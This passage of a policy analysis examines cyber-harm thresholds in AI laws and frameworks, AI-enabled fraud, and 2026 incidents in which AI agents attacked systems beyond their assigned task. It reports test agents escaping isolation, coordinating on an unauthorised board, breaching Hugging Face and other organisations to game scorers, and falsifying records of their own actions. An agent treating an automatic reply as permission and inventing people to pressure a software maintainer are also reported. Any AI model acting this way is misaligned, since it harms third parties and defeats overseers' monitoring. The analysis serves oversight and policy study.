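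"Irreversible" is a strange condition to apply to cyberattacks, because even serious disruptions can be reversed. Ukrainian crews restored power within six hours in 2015, and Colonial Pipeline reopened after about five days. On a strict reading, neither attack would qualify as a disruption of infrastructure, though one that destroyed a large transformer might. If lost time counted as irreversible harm, every disruption would qualify and the condition would exclude nothing.

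The code of practice reduces the problem by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches as well. It gives them two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The phrase "serious harm to property" is still vague, so a company that would rather not report has more room to dispute it than a threshold of a billion dollars.

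### The scale in developers' own policies

OpenAI's figures for severe harm are thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave almost the same figures as examples of catastrophe. It added that an AI model must have directly caused the harm, and that the harm would not have happened without the model. A strict reading would exclude an attack in which people did much of the work, or one that a skilled team could have carried out without the model.

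If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the companies' damage threshold is 200 times California's. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI uses its figure to choose which kinds of danger to track, and a model can reach High without anyone showing that it would cause $200 billion of damage. OpenAI also counts "economic damage", which clearly includes lost business. California's term "property" may not include it, and whether several of the best-known cyberattacks would count under California's rule depends on whether it does.

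### Five attacks, measured against each rule

None of the attacks below involved a frontier model. The table shows only whether the harm would have been large enough and of the right kind to count under each rule if a frontier model had carried out the attack without supervision and the same harm had occurred where that rule applies.

| Attack | Estimated loss | Mainly what kind of loss | California, Illinois and amended RAISE | RAISE as first signed | EU serious incident | OpenAI's scale and Anthropic's in 2023 |
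|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | Disruption and repairs | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Wiped computers and lost business | Probably | Probably | Yes | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion for its owner alone | Response costs and lost business | Unclear | Probably | Probably | No |
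| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (about $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion) | Lost production | Probably not | Possibly | Unclear | No |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Stolen cryptocurrency | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

The loss estimates vary a lot in quality. The $4 billion figure for WannaCry comes from Cyence, which modelled cyber risk for insurers. Other estimates at the time were in the hundreds of millions. The UK health department put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million, of which £73 million was spending on IT after the attack. The $10 billion figure for NotPetya is a White House estimate, and nobody has published a full breakdown. Three of the worst-hit companies, Merck, FedEx and Maersk, account for about $2 billion of it, counting Merck's loss as the $1.4 billion it claimed from insurers.

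UnitedHealth, which owns the payment processor Change Healthcare, reported its own costs, so that figure is firmer. But it leaves out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid for weeks. The Jaguar Land Rover range comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyber events. Its central estimate was £1.9 billion, spread over more than 5,000 British organisations. The Centre attributed most of the loss to lost production of cars and parts.

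The attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost around twice California's threshold but would probably not meet it, because cars that were never built are not damaged property. SB 53 defines property to include intangible property, so data that an attacker has encrypted or wiped very likely counts. The statute gives no rule for valuing that data, though the cost of restoring it seems a fair measure. Merck could claim its NotPetya losses under property insurance partly because the policies expressly covered corrupted data and software. California's definition has no equivalent wording, and a court could read it broadly or narrowly.

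Only the Bybit attack clearly passes, because all the cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers stole from the exchange was somebody's property. But it didn't close a hospital or stop a factory, and few people would call it the worst of the five. The other attacks would have come somewhat closer to passing under the older phrase "rights in money or property", since a hospital that an insurer fails to pay has arguably lost a right to money.

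### What the number is good for

A fixed figure has advantages. A developer can't redefine a billion dollars to suit its latest model, as it could with "significant" or "severe". Complying with three states' laws is also easier when they all use the same figure. And the threshold excludes ordinary breaches, which are so common that an agency would learn very little from receiving reports of them all.

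A damage threshold works less well when developers have to report by a deadline. UnitedHealth put the cost of the Change Healthcare attack at $872 million for the first quarter of 2024, which ended more than five weeks after the attack. By the end of the year the cost was $3.1 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre published its estimate for Jaguar Land Rover about seven weeks after production stopped. A developer that has to report within 15 days, or 72 hours, can't wait for these figures. New York and Illinois count the time from a "reasonable belief", which helps, but a company could still reasonably believe for a month that the damage was $800 million, and so below the threshold.

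California's damage threshold applies to single incidents, so it can miss harm spread across many small attacks. The 200 ransomware gangs in the earlier example did $1 billion of damage a year between them, but no single incident came close to the threshold. If one criminal starts one agent and it attacks thousands of firms, a court might treat the whole campaign as a single incident, as most people would treat NotPetya. It would be much harder to treat attacks by 200 separate gangs that way. The deleted words "scheme, or course of conduct" would have made it easier to count the lone criminal's attacks together, but probably not the gangs' attacks, because the gangs aren't acting together. The first version of RAISE, which had no single-incident rule, might have covered both cases.

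Deaths from cyberattacks are also hard to count, because they are nearly always indirect. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur et al., 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions at infected hospitals but no rise in deaths, and warned that mortality was a crude measure of harm. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. That range includes California's figure, but it covers many attacks over six years, and the researchers could detect the deaths only by comparing large numbers of patients, without being able to identify which patients had died because of the attacks.

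A death can occasionally be linked to a cyberattack. After a 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, King's College Hospital concluded that a long wait for a result had contributed to one patient's death. If an AI model had carried out that attack, the death would probably make it a serious incident under the EU's definition, which includes indirect harm. One death would not meet California's threshold, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

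### Connecting the damage to a model

Even an attack that clearly does enormous damage counts only if it involves a frontier model, which the three state laws define as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Attackers in 2026 mostly used cheaper models, some of which may fall below that threshold. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

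The model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This requirement is easy to apply to an agent that does everything alone. It is much harder to apply when an operator connects more than ten models, as in the operation that Acronis investigated, and could have replaced any one of them. Each developer could say with some reason that its model made no material difference. The investigators might not know which models the attackers used, and a developer whose model runs on somebody else's computers may never learn that its model was used.

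SB 53 doesn't count harm from information a model provides if the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer therefore can't excuse its model by showing that a rival's chatbot provides the same information. This matters mainly for weapons, because the cyber clause is about what a model does rather than what it explains.

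### A high bar for a short report

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object most strongly to using the figure for incident reports. They count four kinds of reportable incident in the state laws, three of which require actual harm. A government would presumably want to know about a dangerous failure before anyone dies, and reporting one takes little effort because the report needs little more than a date and a short description. They also argue that under a law limited to mass casualties and huge losses, governments will learn only what they already know.

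This last point is slightly overstated. Everyone would hear about a billion-dollar attack, but they might not learn that a particular company's model was used in it. The rest of the objection seems right. The same threshold makes more sense for a severe power, such as blocking a model's release, than for a duty to send a short notice. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest requiring light reports for a wider range of incidents and burdensome reports only for narrow categories.

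In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. A California emergency services official told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His office added that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach. The known financial harm was too small to meet that bill's $500 million threshold, but the bill would also have required reports of some incidents that only increased the risk of critical harm.

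OpenAI has since proposed a test with no damage figure. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A breach like Hugging Face's would meet this test on the day it happened, before anyone had added up the damage, but so would many trivial breaches. The proposal concerns monitoring rather than reports to the state.

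SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year, starting by January 2027, what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage.

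## Do phishing, fraud and other deception of people belong?

Of those five attacks, only the Bybit theft clearly meets California's money test, and it worked partly by deceiving people. The hackers changed what the exchange's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved a transfer that looked routine. Many of the most expensive online crimes also depend on deceiving people, and quite a few involve no hacking.

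Social engineering means manipulating people into doing something that helps an attacker, such as revealing a password or resetting an account. Phishing is social engineering by message, usually an email that seems to come from someone the recipient trusts. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one person. Fraud, which is much older than computers, means deceiving someone for gain, usually money.

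### Opening a system or taking the money

In April 2025, attackers impersonated someone to get into the network of the British retailer Marks & Spencer through an outside supplier. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit by about £300 million, all of it because of what the attackers did once they were inside rather than the deception itself.

A year earlier, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like senior colleagues. They were AI-generated fakes, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million in 15 transfers. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems.

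Some crimes fall between hacking and deception. In what the FBI calls business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a supplier and asks a firm to pay an invoice into a new account. Some fraudsters break into the supplier's email, while others only register a similar-looking address. The victim pays either way and may never find out which method was used.

The defences differ too. Requiring a physical security key at login would stop many phishing emails from leading to a break-in, but it would not have helped Arup, though a phone call to head office might have.

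### Where the policies put deception

Of the large developers discussed here, only Meta names fraud in a cyber threshold. In version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, large-scale spear phishing is one of the skills that could bring a model to Cyber 1, the level for compromising whole networks. A separate outcome, Cyber 3, covers mass casualties or significant financial loss from "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams". Long-form scams unfold over weeks of conversation, as in "pig butchering", where the scammer builds a friendship or romance and then steers the victim into a fake investment.

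Cyber 3 dates from Meta's first framework. Version 1.1 of that framework came out on 3 February 2025, according to AGORA's *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025). The original wording was "widespread economic damage" through fraud and scams, as reproduced in the forum post *Meta Frontier AI Framework*. The later wording, "significant financial loss", sounds like a lower bar, but Meta still requires the outcome to be catastrophic, and neither version gives a figure.

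Meta is also much less specific about testing for fraud than for hacking. For hacking, it gives a model ten tries at simple capture-the-flag challenges, and a model that scores below 75% in every category needs no harder tests. For Cyber 3, Meta plans to identify the biggest bottlenecks for scammers and then create a test and a threshold for each. Its two examples of bottlenecks are laundering money and managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts. Neither involves writing a convincing message, which suggests that Meta doesn't think writing is a bottleneck.

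OpenAI treats social engineering and persuasion separately. Social engineering appears in its description of long-range autonomy, a research category with no High or Critical level. Persuasion was a tracked category in the first version of the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI removed it in version 2 because it didn't meet the criteria for severe harm. The company said that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. These measures are mostly aimed at politics, although misuse investigations can also catch fraudsters.

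The later governance document has a category called harmful manipulation, which OpenAI says includes influence operations, election interference and campaigns to sway public opinion. The category has no working tiers yet, and OpenAI thinks monitoring a released model may be more useful than testing it beforehand.

Google has a manipulation level that fits fraud better. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people, making severe harm more likely. A chatbot that talks pensioners out of their savings could qualify, but a model that writes a single email for a person to send probably wouldn't, because the victim never interacts with the model. Google calls the level exploratory and recommends the same protection against model theft as at its cyber level, reasoning that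 the harm would come more slowly and that society could defend itself.

The EU's code of practice also separates harmful manipulation from cyber offence, as does METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based on the code's third draft. The final code's description of harmful manipulation includes deception and personalised targeting of large populations. Mass fraud could fit that description, though the code's main concerns are democracy and fundamental rights. California's law takes a third approach by including theft by false pretences, which means getting property by lying, among the crimes that count if a model commits them without supervision.

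| Policy | Deception used to break into a system | Scams that take money directly |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Contributes to Cyber 1 | Cyber 3 |
| OpenAI | Presumably part of a cyber operation; also mentioned under long-range autonomy | No capability level, unless an autonomous model commits theft or extortion (loss of control) |
| Google | Cyber level, if the added harm is severe | Possibly the exploratory manipulation level |
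| EU code | Cyber offence | Possibly harmful manipulation |
| California's law | Cyberattack, if nobody oversees the model | Theft, if nobody oversees the model |

Suppose a gang uses a model to run romance scams on 100,000 people. This falls between the categories in OpenAI's policies, because the gang breaks into no computers, isn't trying to influence public opinion, and has control of the model. OpenAI would still ban the gang if it noticed, but it has no capability level for judging in advance whether a model is good enough at such scams to need stronger safeguards.

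### Trials of phishing written by models

The best-known trials come from a group of researchers who sent phishing emails to volunteers. The first, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding and colleagues, 2023), had 112 participants. Between 19% and 28% clicked a link in a generic phishing email, 30% to 44% clicked a link in an email written by GPT-4, and 69% to 79% clicked a link in an email that people wrote using a set of rules about what makes emails convincing.

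The group's second trial (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) had 101 participants. By then, an automated system could research each target online and write a personalized email.

| Who wrote the email | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control (existing generic phishing emails) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with some human correction | 56% |

The AI had caught up with the experts, at least on this measure. If the four groups were about the same size, each had some 25 people, so the margin of error on each 54% is about 20 percentage points. The AI could have been noticeably better or worse than the experts. The gap between the personal emails and the control is too wide to be due to chance, but it reflects personalisation as much as AI, since the human experts did equally well. The AI's advantage is that it saves the time an expert has to spend on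 every target.

A third trial looked at older people, whom scammers often target. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports that researchers sent one to three AI-written emails to each of 108 senior volunteers in California, and about 11% fell for one. Anyone who clicked went straight to a page explaining the study. The trial did not include emails written by people for comparison, so it shows that AI-written emails can fool older people, but not that they do so more often than human-written ones.

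Researchers can't easily go much further, because sending targeted attacks to real people raises serious ethical problems. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes a study of emails that a model had tailored to people's public social media posts. To avoid these problems, the researchers asked participants how suspicious the emails looked. They compared the model's emails with 35 real spear-phishing emails from an industry database. This comparison may make the model look better than it is, because an email usually gets into such a database after somebody has recognised it as phishing.

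All of these studies measured only clicks or opinions. Someone who clicks a link has not yet given up a password, and a stolen password may not be enough to give an attacker access.

The strongest recent evidence about money comes from a study of donations rather than phishing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from AISI and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Giving away money is closer to falling for a long-form scam than clicking a link is. But unlike a canvasser, who can succeed without lying, a scammer has to keep up a false identity, often for weeks, ask for far larger sums, and get the money past a bank that may be warning the victim not to pay. The finding makes it hard to argue that models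 aren't persuasive enough for fraud, but it is little evidence about the other parts of the job, which Meta lists as bottlenecks.

### What fraud costs, with and without AI

Americans reported losing $13.7 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2024 to the FBI's complaint centre, according to Security Boulevard's *Meta rolls out anti-scam tools across WhatsApp, Facebook and Messenger*. This was over 80% of all losses reported to the centre. The US Federal Trade Commission counted more than $12.5 billion in fraud losses that year from its own reports. The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together, and both exclude losses that nobody reported.

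By contrast, the FBI's figure for ransomware was only about $12 million. That is far too low, since the attack on Change Healthcare alone cost much more that year. The figure leaves out lost business and repairs, and many firms don't report what they paid. Fraud probably costs more than ransomware, but not a thousand times more.

None of these totals measures harm from AI. Total losses reported to the FBI rose from $3.5 billion in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and then to $16.6 billion in 2024. Fraud was already growing quickly, so AI may have had little to do with the later rise. AISI says AI's share is hard to measure because criminals conceal fraud and reports often don't specify which model they used. Arup is one of the few large cases where AI use is well established.

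### Should one category hold both?

One reason to include phishing is that it was the most common kind of attack in the UK government's 2025 survey of breaches. It was reported by 85% of the businesses that had noticed any breach or attack, although many of those emails presumably fooled nobody. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid also began with phishing. Yet on AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", the model starts inside the network, so it skips the stage at which a real attacker would often have to deceive someone. Criminals do seem to use AI at that stage. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) finds that attempts to misuse the company's chatbot for cyberattacks are concentrated in the early stages, which include choosing targets and preparing lures.

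The argument for including fraud is different and concerns the labour that scams require. In 2023, the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminals might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. If a model can hold the conversations these scams depend on, it removes the sort of bottleneck that OpenAI's High threshold is about. Anyone who includes cheaper ransomware because of its scale needs a reason to exclude cheaper scams.

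One possible reason is that the losses are spread across many victims. The FBI's $13.7 billion came from about 334,000 complaints, or about $41,000 each. At that rate, a scam would need more than 24,000 victims to reach $1 billion, and a court would have to treat them all as one incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, if it begins at $200 billion, is almost 15 times the yearly total. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the policies as addressing "high-severity or extreme risks", and on these figures fraud falls short of that, although its total losses are very large.

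Meta's inclusion of fraud fits poorly with its own rules. Like OpenAI, Meta requires a harm to be immediate or irremediable, and it leaves gradual or partly remediable harms to its other safety processes. Most scams are gradual, and banks can sometimes return the money. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. This shifts the loss to the banks, which gives them a good reason to stop suspicious payments.

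Platforms can also do a lot to stop scams. In March 2026, Meta (2026) said that it had disabled over 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres in a joint operation with police forces, and that Thai police had made 21 arrests. The operation also shows that scammers can already run very large numbers of accounts, but AI might change how many people they need to do it.

But banks and platforms may not use the remedies they have. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* cites a Reuters report that Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. And nobody thinks AI developers should ignore exploits because hospitals could patch their software faster. The better argument for leaving fraud to banks is that developers' safeguards are weaker against it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says the company's deployed system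 refused 99.9% of social-engineering requests, but a scammer can leave out the purpose of a request, and a reminder about an unpaid invoice reads the same whether or not the invoice is real.

The strongest objection to a shared threshold is that the abilities don't rise together. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives scores for several models on social engineering and on writing exploits (ExploitGym):

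| Model | Social engineering | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.7 | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.2 | 14.8 |

The best of the three models at exploits was the worst at social engineering, and the reverse was nearly true. One company's tests of three models aren't much evidence, and differences in how the models were trained to behave may explain some of the gap. Still, a threshold based on exploits would have flagged GPT-5.5 and missed Gemini, which might be more useful to a scammer.

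It therefore makes sense to count phishing as cyber offense when it gives an attacker access to a system, and to test for it as one step of an attack. Direct fraud needs its own threshold, whether a developer classes it as cyber, as Meta does, or as manipulation. It also needs its own tests, because capture-the-flag scores don't measure whether a model could keep up a false romance for weeks. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, provides some of the groundwork. Its tests, developed with police and policy experts, cover romance scams, impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. They run over many exchanges instead of a single request, and simulate criminals with different levels of technical skill.

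## Does it count when the AI attacks without being asked?

Most definitions of cyber offense, like tests that simulate criminals, assume that somebody wants the attack to happen. In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into the systems of several organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The people running the models were mostly testing how well the models could hack.

### Misuse and misalignment

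Google's framework makes the assumption explicit by putting cyber under misuse, which a footnote describes as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models to cause harm". An exfiltrated model is a stolen one. When a model reaches the cyber level, Google requires safeguards such as monitoring and user verification before it releases the model to outsiders, but not before its own staff use it.

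A separate part of the framework covers misalignment, where a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. There, Google also considers high-risk uses inside the company. The lowest level is for models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google can't rule out their "significantly undermining human control". That level doesn't mention hacking.

OpenAI connects the two dangers because it worries that a model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time without direction might get past the company's own monitoring. It therefore requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches High in cybersecurity. The High entries for its other two tracked dangers, biology and AI self-improvement, don't include this requirement.

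Both companies' cyber levels measure what a model can do, not how likely it is to attack without instructions. That likelihood matters because a model with mediocre hacking skills and poor judgement could do more damage than an expert one that stays within bounds. OpenAI comes closest to covering this in a research category on undermining safeguards, which includes a model's "propensity" as well as its ability.

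### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test. The agents had permission to attack prepared software on isolated machines. They were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, and they ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's released models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got online through flaws in the company's own infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took login details and a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

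Two METR employees and a researcher from another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The figures are approximate, partly because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

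OpenAI says a primary motive for the break-in was to look for solutions online, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Either way, they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already got the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they thought the scorer would also check how they got it, but OpenAI's version didn't, so the break-in gained them nothing.

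The attack on Hugging Face is hard to call a misunderstanding, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that it was probably out of bounds and attacked it anyway. Others saw what was happening and refused to take part.

The incident also came close to the danger that OpenAI had described in its framework fifteen months earlier. The agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI already used monitoring on much of its internal work but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It is debatable whether the framework required such protection. Tens of thousands of agents is a large scale, but a test isn't obviously an internal "deployment".

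### Three companies and a government portal

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had breached three organisations. Anthropic had given the models capture-the-flag challenges with fictional targets and told them that everything was simulated and that they had no internet access. The models did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment.

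In the first case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and reached several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and then broke into a company's web application.

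The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in its reasoning that it had reached a real system but carried on. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic hopes this means newer models behave better, but acknowledges that three uncontrolled cases can't show that.

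Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for most of what happened, since the models had instructions to attack something and false information about where they were, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7. An AI-written entry in an OECD database, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), calls the event a malfunction caused by the misconfigured tests, though the entry doesn't represent the OECD's official view.

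According to Anthropic, the models got in with basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, in all three breaches. A threshold for zero-days or hardened targets would therefore be a poor measure of the risk of such an accident.

In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists this among cases of unsanctioned activity during testing.

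### AISI's own incident

AISI had a similar problem in July, when it tested seven models on two simulated networks. OpenAI explains that the agents had permission to attack only those networks. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, but hadn't told them what else they could or couldn't do with it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block hacking.

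AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

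The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so the other nine runs involved Mythos 5. Those nine are 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, and the single run is 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, although agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had the correct instructions.

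### The same behaviour in a simulation

On 28 September, AISI published a study of whether newer models would do something similar. This time the whole internet was simulated, and the tests had no real connection, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. AISI had again switched off the classifiers. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on, and the study measured how often a model completed one when that software was outside the scope of the test.

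| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. AISI's main reservation is that the models may have behaved differently because they noticed that the internet was simulated.

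These results seem to contradict OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The two organisations ran different tests, so both could be right. Completing an attack also requires skill, not just willingness. Suppose both models had attempted an attack in 35% of runs. If Astra had succeeded in 83% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 18%, the completion rates would almost exactly match those in the table. But AISI found that Astra engaged in more unsanctioned activity generally, so skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

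Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that people had told to hack something, often with safeguards switched off. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. After the July breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. This is encouraging, but models run far more often in ordinary use than in tests. If an agent goes beyond its task in one test run in 100 and one ordinary run in 10,000, a million ordinary runs would still produce 100 such events.

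### Cyber offense, loss of control or both?

The simplest way to classify these events is by what the models did. They entered, or tried to enter, other people's systems without permission, so the events count as cyber offense. This fits the victims' experience, since Hugging Face had to deal with stolen login details and compromised servers whether the intrusion came from a criminal or a badly supervised test.

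But a developer that uses only this label may apply the wrong safeguards. Most protections against misuse are meant to stop malicious customers, and none of the tests involved one. Some would still help, because a classifier that blocks attack commands can work regardless of who wanted the attack. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. The models were running without these protections because developers switch them off in tests to measure a model's full ability.

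Classifying the events as loss of control emphasizes who decided to attack. The natural safeguards are then better isolation, monitoring of the model's reasoning, training it to stop when a task is impossible, and giving someone the authority to end a run. These apply before release, when all of the incidents with a published account took place. OpenAI's governance framework already classifies some autonomous crimes this way. The label fits the Hugging Face breach well but Anthropic's incidents less well. Those are more like a penetration tester breaking into the wrong building because the client wrote down the wrong address. The building's owner has still suffered a break-in, but the tester hasn't defied anyone.

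OpenAI's experience is a good reason to use both labels. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, which the security team treated as a security incident. The team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the affected service. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. The people responsible had fixed flaws without realising that the models would keep looking for others. OpenAI later concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

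For Google, the choice of label could determine whether internal use requires extra safeguards, since its cyber section requires only protection against model theft and the usual controls on staff. Even the misalignment section might not cover a case like OpenAI's. It applies to high-risk internal deployment but not to "further development", and a company could plausibly describe a test of an unreleased model as either.

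The label has less effect on who must be told under the laws discussed earlier, which depend largely on the harm. California's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks, for instance, applies whether or not anyone ordered the attack. Google says it aims to inform governments if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so a break-in by a model rated below that level wouldn't trigger the commitment.

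If an event counts as cyber offense, the victim clearly needs to know. Loss of control is a reason to tell other developers and testers too, because their models might do the same. OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July served both purposes, the second by leading Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations three days later, although the earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations it initially managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

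## Why did some frameworks monitor cyber without a binding threshold?

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had no cyber threshold when the company's models broke into three organisations in 2026. The first version, from September 2023, named cyberattacks as a possible catastrophe. Anthropic has rewritten the policy's treatment of cyber twice since then, committing itself to less each time. This history also matters to other developers because, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the EU built on frameworks of this kind.

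### From a general trigger to a watch list

Anthropic (2023) built version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. A model reached the third level, ASL-3, if access to it would substantially increase the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, "either by proliferating capabilities, lowering costs, or enabling new methods of attack". The definition didn't mention any particular weapon, and Anthropic listed cyber threats among its examples of misuse. A model that made catastrophic cyberattacks much cheaper would therefore have reached ASL-3. Anthropic would then have had to pause until it could protect the model from theft by most criminals, and delay release until it had strong safeguards against misuse.

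This commitment was formally binding, but Anthropic had not yet worked out how to tell when a model had reached the level in cyber. It started with biological weapons and said it expected to develop cyber tests with experts before models posed substantial risks. It also warned that such tests were "fundamentally difficult" and that people disagreed about the threats. Anthropic did, however, require that before it released an ASL-3 model, experts try and fail to get seriously dangerous help from it in several areas, including cybersecurity. It expected this testing to take many dozens of hours per area.

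In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the general trigger with thresholds for specific capabilities. Each danger then needed its own threshold, and cyber didn't get one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but puts "Cyber Operations" alone on a separate list of capabilities that require investigation. The changelog records no change to cyber in versions 2.1 or 2.2, so that listing probably dates from version 2.0.

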